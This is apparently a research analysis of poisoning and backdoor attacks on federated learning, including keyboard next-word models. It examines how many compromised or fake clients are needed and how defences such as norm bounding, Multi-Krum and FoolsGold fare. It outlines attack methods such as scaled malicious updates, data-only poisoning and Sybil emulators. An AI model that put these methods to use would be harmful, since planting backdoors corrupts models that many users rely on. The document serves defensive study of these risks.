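In Chen and colleagues' first example, the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker wants at least four of the 10 to be malicious with 99% probability. They calculate that this takes 71 malicious clients, which is correct if the server can pick the same client twice in a round. Without repeats, 69 are enough, which hardly changes the conclusion.

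The 99% requirement matters more. An attacker with only 10 of the 100 clients has a 0.8% chance of getting four or more into a given round. Over 500 rounds, that should happen about four times, with a 98% chance of it happening at least once. Whether a few such rounds are enough depends on the attack and the defence, but an attacker does not always need to control 40% of every cohort.

Their other calculation concerns an attack lasting five consecutive rounds. With one client in ten selected each round, they put the chance at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. But this is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five given rounds, and an attacker with several clients doesn't need the same one each time. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 67%, and the chance that five consecutive rounds all do is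 13%. Over hundreds of rounds, such a run is almost certain to occur.

The result is very different at 0.1%, one of the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. The probability that five given rounds in a row all include an attacker is about 3 in 10 million with cohorts of 50 and 97% with cohorts of 5,000. Chen and colleagues are right that a single client can't sustain an attack, but a coordinated group can if the cohorts are large.

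### Whether every client is equally likely to be selected

All these figures assume that the server draws clients uniformly from the population, but real systems don't. Google's server picks at random, but only among the phones that are connected at the time. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their system departs from the equal participation that the standard training method assumes. A phone needs an unmetered network for training, which most people in some countries rarely have, and the 2019 system also required a recent version of Android and at least 2 gigabytes of memory. Xu and colleagues likewise say that such a system has limited control over sampling, and they chose a privacy method that doesn't require uniform selection.

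If malicious clients take part r times as often as honest ones, the formula of Maric and Abbas puts their expected share of the cohort at

M · r / (M · r + 1 − M)

A phone that an attacker has bought and left plugged in is always eligible for training. Bonawitz and colleagues saw the number of participating phones in a mainly American population vary by a factor of four over a day, so a fixed number of such phones could make up four times as large a share of participants in the quietest hours as at the peak. A compromised phone that is eligible only when its owner charges it lacks this advantage, although malware might misreport whether the phone is charging.

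Attackers can also increase their share of a round by responding quickly. Google's server typically invites 130% of the phones it needs and ignores the slowest. An attacker who fabricates an update instead of training can respond at once and never be discarded, which raises the malicious share by a factor of at most about 1.3. Huba and colleagues confirmed at Meta, on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, that this practice biases the sample against slow devices, which often hold the most data. Meta's asynchronous mode, in which the server uses updates as they arrive, showed almost no such bias.

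Limits on repeat participation restrict how often an attacker's phones can train. Gboard, for example, uses a timer that keeps a phone from training again until a set period has passed. For Spanish in Spain, with an estimated 4.21 million phones and 6,500 per round, a phone trains about once every 647 rounds on average. With a 24-hour timer, the shortest gap that Xu and colleagues report is 313 rounds. Compromised phones that returned as soon as the timer allowed would therefore take part about twice as often as average, so if they were 0.01% of all phones, they would make up about 0.02% of the participants in a round.

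But the phone itself runs the timer and keeps the participation history that Meta's system uses to make selection fair. An attacker who controls the software could ignore either, and a server that admits phones anonymously might not notice. If honest phones were available 1% of the time and malicious ones always, r would be 100, and a malicious share of 0.01% of the population would become about 1% of the cohort. No published measurement shows that anyone has done this, but a cap on the malicious share of the population also caps the malicious share of the cohort only if the server itself can limit how often a device returns.

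Each model's population is also much smaller than Gboard's billion installations, because Google trains separate models by language and country. Xu and colleagues estimate that these populations range from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. In the smallest, 0.01% is 80 phones, which would cost $2,000 at the $25 price used earlier, while 10% of the cohort is still 650 phones in every round. Each phone in that population would take part about 24 times in 3,000 rounds, rather than at most once. It would receive several versions of the shared model, as XFED requires, but on average more than 120 rounds apart.

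## How much accuracy a small compromised share costs in experiments

Few poisoning experiments use a share of malicious clients as small as 0.01% or 0.1%, so the direct evidence for premise 3 comes almost entirely from Shejwalkar and colleagues. They simulated federated training on three public datasets because Gboard and similar applications train on private data.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Cohort | Rounds | 0.01% of clients | 0.1% of clients |
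|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognise handwritten characters (62 classes) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 3.4 | 34 |
| CIFAR10 | Classify small photographs (10 classes) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Purchase | Classify shoppers by what they buy (100 classes) | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 | 5 |

FEMNIST contains the handwriting of 3,400 people, each of whom would normally count as one client, so 0.01% would be a third of a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain in their appendix that they split each person's data into ten parts to get 34,000 clients, which brings 0.01% to three or four. They don't explain what 0.01% meant for the other two datasets, where it comes to a tenth of a client and half a client. They report losses at this share, so they can't have rounded down to zero. If they rounded up to one client, the true share on CIFAR10 was 0.1%. They may instead have made each place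 in the cohort malicious with a probability of 0.01%, which would be a fair way to imitate a much larger population.

In the data poisoning attacks, malicious clients trained on wrongly labelled examples. One method swapped labels by a fixed rule, so that in a ten-class task class 0 became class 9, class 1 became class 8, and so on. Another trained a stand-in model and gave each example the label to which this model assigned the lowest probability. For model poisoning, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran three published attacks and one of their own, projected gradient ascent. In that attack, a malicious client trains the model to increase its error on normal data, then rescales the update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allows. The attackers knew the aggregation rule but had only the compromised clients' data.

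### Losses under plain averaging

In their introduction, Shejwalkar and colleagues report these accuracies for a server that simply averages the updates:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning at 0.1% | Model poisoning at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures in the paper's introduction don't match those in its results section. The introduction gives accuracy losses of 2 points under data poisoning and 10 under model poisoning. In the results section, accuracy starts at 82.3% and falls by about 5 points under data poisoning and about 2 under model poisoning. Mixing up the two attacks would explain the 2s, but not the difference between 5 and 10. The preprint by Shejwalkar and colleagues has the same figures in its introduction. For Purchase, the appendix puts the accuracy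 without an attack at 81.2%, about four points below the figure in the introduction. It is unclear which numbers are right.

Even a loss of 10 points is surprisingly small, because Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one attacker. A FEMNIST run involves 25,000 selections, of which about 2.5 on average are malicious at a share of 0.01%. The attack should therefore have ruined the model by the end of training in about 92% of runs, since that is the chance of at least one malicious selection. In half of all runs, the first comes before round 140.

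The reported losses are small because of how Shejwalkar and colleagues measure them. They subtract the best accuracy the model reaches in any round under attack from the best it reaches without the attack. If an attacker ruins the model in round 140, they still count the best accuracy from the first 139 rounds. The loss therefore depends mostly on how much the model still had to learn when the first malicious client arrived. This is partly luck, which might explain some of the gap between 2 and 10 points.

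It also means that the result doesn't apply to large cohorts. If the server selects 5,000 clients per round, an attacker with 0.01% of the population will usually get one selected within the first three rounds, when the model has learned almost nothing. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that production systems reach high accuracy even with plain averaging, but for model poisoning, their description of the attack supports this only for small cohorts. Premise 3 can hold without this claim, because the argument's conclusion assumes that the server has a simple defence.

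### Whether a server can undo late damage

Cao and Gong's worst case, in which a compromised client is selected near the end of training, is unlikely only if the malicious share and the cohorts are both small. They accept that it is unlikely when the share is small, but at a share of 0.01%, the chance that the last ten rounds include a malicious client is 5% with cohorts of 50 and 99% with cohorts of 5,000.

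They object to plain averaging on the assumption that the operator releases the model from the last round. Shejwalkar and colleagues count the best accuracy over all rounds, so they in effect assume instead that the server stores every version of the model, tests each one and releases the best. Such a server loses very little to a late attack, because it can release the version from the round before the attack.

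An early attack causes more trouble because the server has to go back and continue training. Suppose the server tests the model after every round and discards any round that ruins it. At a compromised share of 0.01%, it discards one round in 200 with cohorts of 50. With cohorts of 5,000 it discards 39%, so training takes about 65% more rounds, which is a lot but still feasible. At 0.1%, ten times the ceiling for model poisoning, only about one round in 150 would be usable with cohorts of 5,000, so going back would no longer be practical.

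The server also needs to test the model, either on its own test set or by asking clients to measure accuracy on their data. Malicious clients could report false results, but if they send 0.01% of the reports, they can shift the average accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Random error is larger. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a sudden fall of 3 points would stand out. An attack that keeps the model a few points below its potential throughout training would cause no sudden fall, and the server would have no better version to restore.

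Research on repairing poisoned models usually requires more of the server than returning to an earlier version. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) assumes the server has already identified the malicious clients, stopped training and removed them. Under secure aggregation, the server would struggle to identify anyone, but it could still notice that the combined model had collapsed and restore an earlier one.

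Norm bounding makes most of this unnecessary because it limits the size of a malicious client's update in every round, including the last. Cao and Gong's objection is a good reason to test the result whenever plain averaging is used.

### Losses under norm bounding and other defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about 1 point on any of the three datasets when the compromised share of clients was at most 0.1% for data poisoning or 0.01% for model poisoning. This is a weak test of model poisoning because a FEMNIST run at 0.01% includes two or three malicious updates out of 25,000, and norm bounding shrinks even those. A large loss of accuracy would have been very surprising.

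Their results at 1% are better evidence. At that share, about 250 of the 25,000 updates are malicious, yet accuracy fell by less than 1 point. They report this for every rule and dataset in the results section, but only for "most" settings in the introduction. If 1% does so little harm, 0.01% should do even less, and this is the strongest experimental support for premise 3.

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean had an advantage in these tests because Shejwalkar and colleagues define both rules with the true number of malicious clients in the cohort, which a real server wouldn't know. Norm bounding had no such advantage, and the attackers knew its threshold and scaled their updates to exactly that length.

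Because the effects of slow poisoning might add up, they also trained for 5,000 rounds with model poisoning at a share of 0.1%. Accuracy kept improving under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean but fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding. That could be a larger loss than in the shorter runs at 1%, and it occurred under the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend as sufficient and light on computation.

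If attackers with a 0.1% share push the model by an average of at most 0.001τ per round, where τ is the threshold, they could move it by up to 5τ over 5,000 rounds. With a 0.01% share, the limit would be 0.5τ. The long test therefore went well beyond what premise 2 allows a model poisoner, and the model remained usable. But an operator who suspects a share of 0.1% shouldn't expect to lose only 1 point of accuracy in a run of several thousand rounds.

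With 10% of clients compromised, the more elaborate rules offered no extra protection. The trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR10, although its theoretical guarantee is supposed to hold up to 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that their data poisoning attacks could get past norm bounding at shares this high. These results help an operator choose between defences, but premise 3 does not cover a 10% share.

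None of the three tasks resembles predicting the next word on a keyboard, which is an obvious gap in the experiments. The simulated cohorts were also about a hundred times smaller than the largest real ones, but this matters less with norm bounding, because the average shift that compromised clients cause in the model then doesn't depend on cohort size.

### Whether data poisoning is the weaker threat

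Premise 2 allows ten times as many clients for data poisoning as for model poisoning, so the amount of harm each client can do matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the function max(x, y) to illustrate why altered data can't produce every possible update. Its gradient (the rate of change that training uses to adjust parameters) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, whereas a model poisoner can send any number.

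The losses reported above depend heavily on the amount of poisoned data. An honest FEMNIST client holds about 20 examples, but each attacker trained on 20,000. On CIFAR10, each malicious client had 50,000 examples, as many as the whole training set. Shejwalkar and colleagues think a phone could process at most about 100 times the average client's data in one round. Within that limit, they found negligible losses under the robust rules. They recommend capping the size of each client's dataset as a simple defence.

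Such a cap is particularly useful against data poisoning because the attacker has left the app intact, so the app can still limit training to, say, 2,000 examples. An attacker who has taken over the training software can ignore the cap.

Their account of plain averaging is less consistent. They describe the accuracy loss on FEMNIST as negligible when up to 1% of clients are compromised, even if each attacker has 1,000 times the average amount of data. That is hard to reconcile with the 5-point loss they report elsewhere with 0.1% of clients compromised and 20,000 examples per attacker.

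Later researchers looked for stronger attacks that use only data. In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), malicious clients left their data and labels unchanged but trained repeatedly on examples that were hard for a stand-in model. Their updates resembled those from honest training, but they made the shared model worse at classifying new images.

The simulation had 100 clients, ten of them selected per round, and a small CIFAR10 model that reached 59.1% without an attack. With 10% of clients malicious, the model lost this many points:

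| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An established model poisoning attack | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| BadSampler, stronger version | 19.3 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

In this test, carefully selecting genuine data did more harm than writing updates directly. But the attacker has to replace the part of the training software that picks the examples, which is harder than putting bad data on someone's phone. The difficulty is closer to that of model poisoning, for which the ceiling is 0.01% of clients.

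The smallest share that Liu and colleagues tested was 5%, at which the same attack reduced accuracy by 8.6 points under plain averaging. They present 10% as a practical upper limit for data poisoning and cite Shejwalkar and colleagues for their practical settings, but that paper's limit is 0.1%. Their results are therefore not evidence of what an attacker can do within the ceilings.

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested the theoretical limit more directly. They first computed a harmful gradient, as a model poisoner would, and then searched for images that would produce a similar gradient in ordinary training. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the parameters of a typical neural network.

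Poisoned images could make training collapse even when they only approximately reproduced a harmful gradient. When these images made up 1% of every batch (the small group of examples used for one training step), training with basic gradient descent and plain averaging collapsed in three out of four runs. Under the same conditions, attackers who sent harmful gradients directly reduced the model to about 10% accuracy, which is random guessing among ten classes.

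The result depended on the training method. With Adam, a common algorithm that rescales each step, the best accuracy on held-out data fell only from 67.1% to 66.3% when 1% of the images were poisoned. At 20%, it fell to 62.1%, and the model needed 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, up from four. Multi-Krum generally helped too, although 5% poisoned images still severely damaged a version set to tolerate 10%.

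Bouaziz and colleagues tested the version of each model that had performed best on held-out data, and the attack at 1% still caused serious damage. Stopping early limited the harm, but when attackers take part in every step from the beginning, the server may have no good stored version to return to.

The argument from the max function shows only that data poisoning is more constrained, and data poisoning isn't inherently mild. The practical case for ranking it lower is stronger. Bouaziz and colleagues let their attacker see the current model parameters and craft new images at every step, which they call impractical for now. On a phone, the attacker would have to break into the app to see those parameters, and could then write the update directly. The smallest share they tested is also ten times the ceiling for data poisoning.

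### Data poisoning across organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues separately tested cross-silo training with 50 organisations that all took part in every round. The attacker controlled some of the organisations' users, such as bank customers, rather than the organisations themselves. Each compromised user supplied 100 times the average amount of data, all of it mislabelled. The attacker either spread these users evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few.

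Compromised users had no noticeable effect on accuracy, even under plain averaging, whether they were concentrated in a few organisations or spread evenly across all of them. When they were concentrated, the many unaffected organisations outweighed the few poisoned ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise attribute the result for the even spread to the large number of honest users in each organisation. That explanation works better for very small shares. If each compromised user supplies 100 times the normal amount of data, a 0.1% share of users contributes about 9% of all the data, but a 1% share contributes about half.

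The experiment didn't test model poisoning by an organisation, which the paper describes as impractical. Its results are therefore reassuring about dishonest customers but provide no evidence about the harm a dishonest bank could do.

### Tests with shares of 1% to 10%

Chen and colleagues built TFLlib, a software framework for testing attacks under more realistic conditions, and concluded that earlier research often overstates the risk. They simulated 100 clients, with ten chosen at random each round, and made 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the clients malicious. The six datasets covered images, text and tables of hospital and shopping records. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for the rest, and the server used plain averaging with no defence.

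The framework includes untargeted attacks, but Chen and colleagues have so far published results only for backdoors. They compared an "ideal" setting, in which clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, with a "practical" one in which all three varied. For each attack, they averaged the success rate over the last 10% of rounds and measured how much it fluctuated. This tests durability more strictly than taking the best result over all rounds, because an attack that works only briefly scores badly.

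Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets in the ideal setting, but success in the practical setting depended heavily on the dataset and the method. On hospital records, an attack that used rare inputs remained effective, while three others were much less effective. On shopping records, an attack that divided its trigger among several clients worked well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on normal inputs also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several backdoors still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

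Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to random selection and small malicious shares. But by their definitions, the two settings differ only in how varied the clients are, and they tested the same malicious shares in both. The comparison is good evidence that varied clients make some backdoors less reliable, but it doesn't show how much earlier studies exaggerated by assuming too many attackers or letting them take part in every round.

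It also does not test premise 3, which concerns untargeted attacks on a server with a simple defence. Even the smallest share, 1%, is a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning. Chen and colleagues consider 1% to 10% realistic because large botnets are expensive, but Shejwalkar and colleagues arrived at much lower figures for the same reason.

More attackers didn't always make the backdoors more successful in these tests. Untargeted attacks seem more predictable. In tests by Mouri and colleagues with 10,000 clients, the XFED attack did steadily more harm as the malicious share rose. A larger malicious share can also make a defence work better. In Mouri and colleagues' tests with full participation, FoolsGold, which treats clients with very similar updates as attackers, performed poorly against a few attackers and better against many.

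## Whether backdoors need many compromised clients

The experiments behind premise 3 covered only untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues say they left out backdoors because untargeted attacks affect every user, can go unnoticed for a long time, and pose a harder problem that nobody had yet studied under production conditions.

The third reason also counts against extending their results to backdoors. If backdoors are easier than untargeted attacks, the failure of untargeted attacks with a small share of compromised clients is weak evidence that backdoors would fail too. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while untargeted label flipping has no effect even on an undefended model.

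### Why fewer clients may be enough

A backdoor attacker only has to overcome the influence on the model of honest clients whose data bear on the chosen inputs, rather than that of all honest clients, as an untargeted attacker must.

Suppose 0.01% of a keyboard's users are malicious and want it to complete a certain phrase with a brand name. If 1% of honest users type that phrase, those users outnumber the attackers 100 to one. If only one user in 100,000 types it, the attackers outnumber them ten to one. Training on honest users' data can still erase the backdoor by accident, because different inputs share parameters, but nothing in that data specifically corrects it.

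### One update under plain averaging

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can plant a backdoor in one round. The attacker starts from the current model θ and trains it on a mix of normal and backdoored examples to produce a backdoored model X. Averaging would dilute an ordinary update, X − θ, to almost nothing, so the attacker sends γ(X − θ), with γ large enough to offset the averaging. The new shared model is then approximately X. This works best late in training, when honest updates nearly cancel each other out.

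The main test was word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users as clients and 100 of them selected per round. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". After a single malicious update, backdoor accuracy (how often the model gives the attacker's chosen output on the chosen inputs) rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined. Accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

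Attackers with 0.01% of the clients, or eight users, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. That share of clients is the ceiling for model poisoning in premise 2. The accuracy is somewhat high for random selection, though. Together, the eight users should be selected about once in 100 rounds, and often late or not at all, so even a backdoor that never faded would average only about 36%. Luck may explain the difference, or the attackers may have taken part before the measurement began.

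Data poisoning took far more clients to achieve a similar effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the number at 400 in their introduction but at 2.5% of clients, about 2,100, in their results. Both figures are well above the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning.

### Norm bounding and noise

The attack depends on sending a very long update, so norm bounding, which limits the length of updates, should weaken it. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied this limit and added noise, with 1,000 clients per round, about 5% of those clients, or 50, had to be attackers to plant a backdoor in a single round. Even if 1% of the population were malicious, a round of 1,000 clients would practically never include 50 attackers. But this test covered only one round, and attackers can also build up a backdoor slowly.

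Sun and colleagues tested repeated attacks on a model that recognises handwritten digits, using data from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. The attackers made up 3.3% or 0.33% of clients, about 110 or 11 people. Without a defence, the backdoor was much less effective when they made up less than 1%. Results were similar whether attackers were selected at random or took part on a fixed schedule, though the fixed schedule worked slightly better for them.

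Sun and colleagues then tested norm bounding with one attacker in every round, equivalent to a 3.3% share. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of normal accuracy, even though the attackers knew the threshold. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise reduced the backdoor's success. This is good evidence for norm bounding at a share 330 times the ceiling for model poisoning, but Sun and colleagues noted that attackers might find better ways to spread an attack over several rounds.

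The defence also seems to work less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the method on other datasets. Norm bounding cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on CIFAR10 photographs, but left it at 60% to 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. That model predicts the next word, which is the task closest to Gboard's, so the results on digits and photographs may overstate how well the defence would protect a keyboard.

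### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, deliberately chose inputs that were missing from the honest clients' data.

| Task | Clients | Cohort | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 200 | 10 | Label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s |
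| Larger photographs | 1,000 | 10 | Mislabel people in certain ethnic dress |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Rate praise of the director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Complete sentences about Athens negatively |

They report that such backdoors succeed on all five tasks when 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious. When clients were selected at random and 0.5% to 5% of them were malicious, fewer attackers took longer to plant the backdoor but still succeeded if training continued long enough. The models were already partly trained when the attacks began, which helps the attacker.

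In the tests of defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round, an attacker share of 1% for the small photographs and the tweets and 0.33% for the digits. Attackers who wrote their own updates and kept them within the length limit got past norm bounding, Krum and Multi-Krum. Krum sometimes helped them by discarding the honest updates and keeping the malicious one. Attackers who only altered their data also got past norm bounding, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them on the photographs.

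Adding more noise could stop the backdoor, but it also reduced normal accuracy, especially on rare images. Krum had a similar drawback. It rejected honest clients who held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, because their updates looked unusual.

The attack weakened when honest clients held correct examples of the chosen inputs, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. A real population of millions is more likely than 200 simulated clients to include people with such examples, so these results probably overstate the danger for all but the rarest inputs.

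### Recent tests and how long backdoors last

Many recent experiments still make far more than 1% of clients malicious. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes 10% as few attackers. *BackFed* (2025), a standard set of backdoor tests, selects clients at random but also makes 10% of them malicious. Chen and colleagues tested shares starting at 1% and found that some backdoors worked and others didn't.

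Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested smaller shares of malicious clients with random selection in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. In their attack, the malicious clients agree on one backdoored model in advance. Whenever the server selects one of them, it sends an update that pulls the shared model towards that target. Because these updates share a target, they don't cancel each other out as honest updates partly do.

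With 0.5% of clients compromised, and despite robust training methods, the attack planted a backdoor in the models of 15% of honest clients, with a success rate above 70%. Lai and colleagues stress that an average over all clients can hide serious harm to some of them. But 0.5% is 50 times the 0.01% ceiling for model poisoning.

A backdoor also has to last, because a small group of attackers may wait many rounds before being selected again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early in training faded quickly, while those planted after about 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last a long time. Even a weak backdoor, which made the model complete the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update.

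Newer backdoors last longer. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed the model's internal representations so that inputs with the trigger resembled normal examples of the target class. The backdoor still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, while conventional ones typically faded after 100 to 200. They assumed a single malicious client that took part in a limited number of rounds. *DOPA* (2025) also used one malicious client and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds against the trimmed mean. But attacking less often reduces backdoor accuracy, which in *STAIN-FL* (2026) peaked at an average of 57% for occasional attacks and 77% for continuous ones under plain averaging.

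These durability results don't establish what 0.01% of a large population could do, but a rough calculation is possible. Norm bounding limits the attackers' average push per round to M · τ, the malicious share times the threshold. If a fraction 1/L of the accumulated push fades each round, the total levels off at no more than

M · τ · L

For the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an update of length 53.3 after multiplying it by 80, so the model itself had to move by only about 0.67. With a threshold τ of 15, one of those they used, this is 0.044τ. Attackers who control 5% of a cohort can move the model that far in one round, which agrees with what Bagdasaryan and colleagues found.

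| Malicious share | Largest total push if L = 150 | Largest total push if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.015τ | 0.1τ |
| 0.1% | 0.15τ | 1τ |
| 1% | 1.5τ | 10τ |

With 0.01% of clients compromised, a backdoor that faded at the conventional rate would move the model about a third of the required distance, while a very durable one could move it more than far enough. With 0.1%, either could. This estimate assumes that every malicious update has the maximum length and points in exactly the right direction, and it combines fading times and distances from different models. It shows that norm bounding alone may not rule out such an attack, even at the ceiling for model poisoning, but not that the attack would work.

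### Share or number of attackers

The Reddit experiments varied the number of attackers within a fixed population, so the number and the share rose together. They therefore can't show that a handful of attackers, such as the eight Reddit users, is enough in any population. Lai and colleagues found only modest differences between 0.1% and 1% attackers for two older attacks, but the number and the share also rose together in that comparison, which used a population of 5,600. A proper test would keep the number of attackers fixed and enlarge the population.

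Under plain averaging, the number of times the server selects an attacker matters most, since one selection can be enough. If c of N clients are malicious, the expected number over T rounds with cohorts of n is

c · n · T / N

If eight phones among a billion were compromised, they would be selected a combined 0.12 times on average in 3,000 rounds of 5,000 clients. In the largest Gboard population that Xu and colleagues report, 16.6 million phones with 6,500 selected per round, eight compromised phones would be selected about nine times over the same number of rounds. A small fixed number of compromised phones can therefore be enough in a large population, but not in an arbitrarily large one unless the number of rounds or clients per round also grows.

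With norm bounding, being selected once is no longer enough for an attacker to plant a backdoor, and the share of compromised clients matters more. The attackers' average influence on the model stays the same if the population and the number of attackers both double, but it halves if only the population doubles.

### Whether harm to a few inputs is small

A backdoor that affects one prediction in a million can lower average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which counts as no harm by the measure Shejwalkar and colleagues used. But if a billion people each received 100 predictions a day, the backdoor would produce 100,000 wrong predictions daily.

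How much that matters depends on the application. A keyboard user can ignore an odd suggestion, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that even one suggested word may influence someone's opinion of a person or a brand. They also describe a car that mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign, which could be dangerous even if it happened only once. Wang and colleagues point out that errors on rare inputs can mainly affect small groups, such as people who wear a particular kind of dress. Such errors would barely change an average over all users.

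The rarest triggers are the easiest to plant but often the least useful. A keyboard backdoor triggered by a phrase that only the attacker types harms nobody else. A phrase that many people type would affect more users, but their data would also help to correct the backdoor. A secret trigger could still be valuable to an attacker who wants to fool a face recognition system.

Going back to an earlier model helps only if the operator notices the backdoor, and a test set may contain none of the affected inputs. Wang and colleagues proved that checking a network for every possible backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases. An operator can still test phrases or images that would be attractive targets.

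Premise 3 is therefore well supported only for average accuracy on a server with a simple defence. For backdoors, it fails under plain averaging when 0.01% of clients are compromised. With norm bounding, it may still hold at that share. The successful attacks on defended models used at least 0.3% of clients, about 30 times as many, but the calculation above does not rule out a durable backdoor with fewer.

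## Attacks with fake clients that hold no genuine data

The ceilings in premise 2 limit an attacker's share only if premise 1 is true and attackers can't add clients of their own. The concern that attackers could add clients is older than federated learning.

### Sybil attacks

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data or do calculations for one another without a central operator. These networks limit the harm from bad participants by giving the same job to several participants. Douceur pointed out that this fails if one participant can pose as many, and he called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

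"The Sybil Attack" (Douceur, 2002) proved that without a trusted central authority, a large network can't realistically prevent one attacker from posing as many participants. Participants can test strangers by setting each one a task that takes up most of a computer's resources, such as a hard puzzle. But someone with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable computer can pass as ten participants. And unless everyone takes the test at the same time, a single computer can pass it repeatedly under new names.

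Federated learning has a central server, so Douceur's proof doesn't rule out effective protection against fake clients. But the server needs a way to verify that two clients are different devices. Douceur mentions cryptographic keys built into hardware, which work only if one trusts whoever vouches for them. His results suggest that, without such a check, one powerful computer could imitate several phones at once and, because phones check in at different times, one batch after another.

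### Sybils in federated learning

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed that an attack may need only two added clients. Ten honest clients trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and each held examples of only one digit. The attacker added clients that held 1s labelled as 7s. The final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one such client and 96.2% with two. With two, its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

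The two attackers made up 17% of the 12 clients, but they outnumbered honest clients with examples of the digit 1 by two to one, because only one honest client had any. In a real population, many people's data would include a common digit or word, so an attacker would need far more clients to outweigh them.

Fung and colleagues also proposed FoolsGold, a defence based on the assumption that an attacker's clients share a goal and so send similar updates. The server compares the directions of clients' updates, including those from past rounds, and gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually alike. Unlike Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, FoolsGold does not require an estimate of the number of attackers.

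But FoolsGold requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also notes that FoolsGold scales poorly, because it compares every pair of clients, as Multi-Krum does, and uses a lot of memory.

A later paper by Fung and colleagues, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), described further tactics, such as having fake clients leave and rejoin under new names so that the server can't connect them to their past behaviour. The paper also demonstrated an attack that wastes resources rather than spoiling the model. Many servers stop training when the model no longer improves, but five Sybils alongside ten honest clients could distort the measurement of improvement and keep training going for as long as the attacker wished. Multi-Krum prevented this only when it was set to tolerate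 more attackers than were present.

### The case for emulators

Cao and Gong use the possibility of Sybils to object to the argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues. An attacker who emulates phones has no antimalware software or system alerts to evade. Cao and Gong point to Android-x86, an open-source project for running Android on PCs, and to NoxPlayer and BlueStacks, two emulators for playing mobile games on a computer. Modern emulators can run many virtual phones on one machine and give the attacker root access to each.

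Emulated phones could also make up a larger share of each cohort than of the population, because they can always appear available for training.

However, Cao and Gong give no price for an emulated phone and did not try to enrol any in a real deployment. They simulated the attack with 100 fake clients, which a few computers could probably run, but matching 10% of Gboard's installations would take about 100 million.

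### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Earlier untargeted attacks distorted honest updates computed from genuine users' data, which fake clients don't have. Cao and Gong assume that the attacker sees only the versions of the shared model that the server sends out, and doesn't know the aggregation rule or the learning rate.

Cao and Gong first tried two simple attacks. In one, the fake clients sent large amounts of random noise. In the other, they reversed the shared model's most recent change, greatly enlarged it, and sent the result. Neither attack did much damage when the server used a robust rule. Cao and Gong suspected that the attacks kept changing direction, so that one round undid the effect of another.

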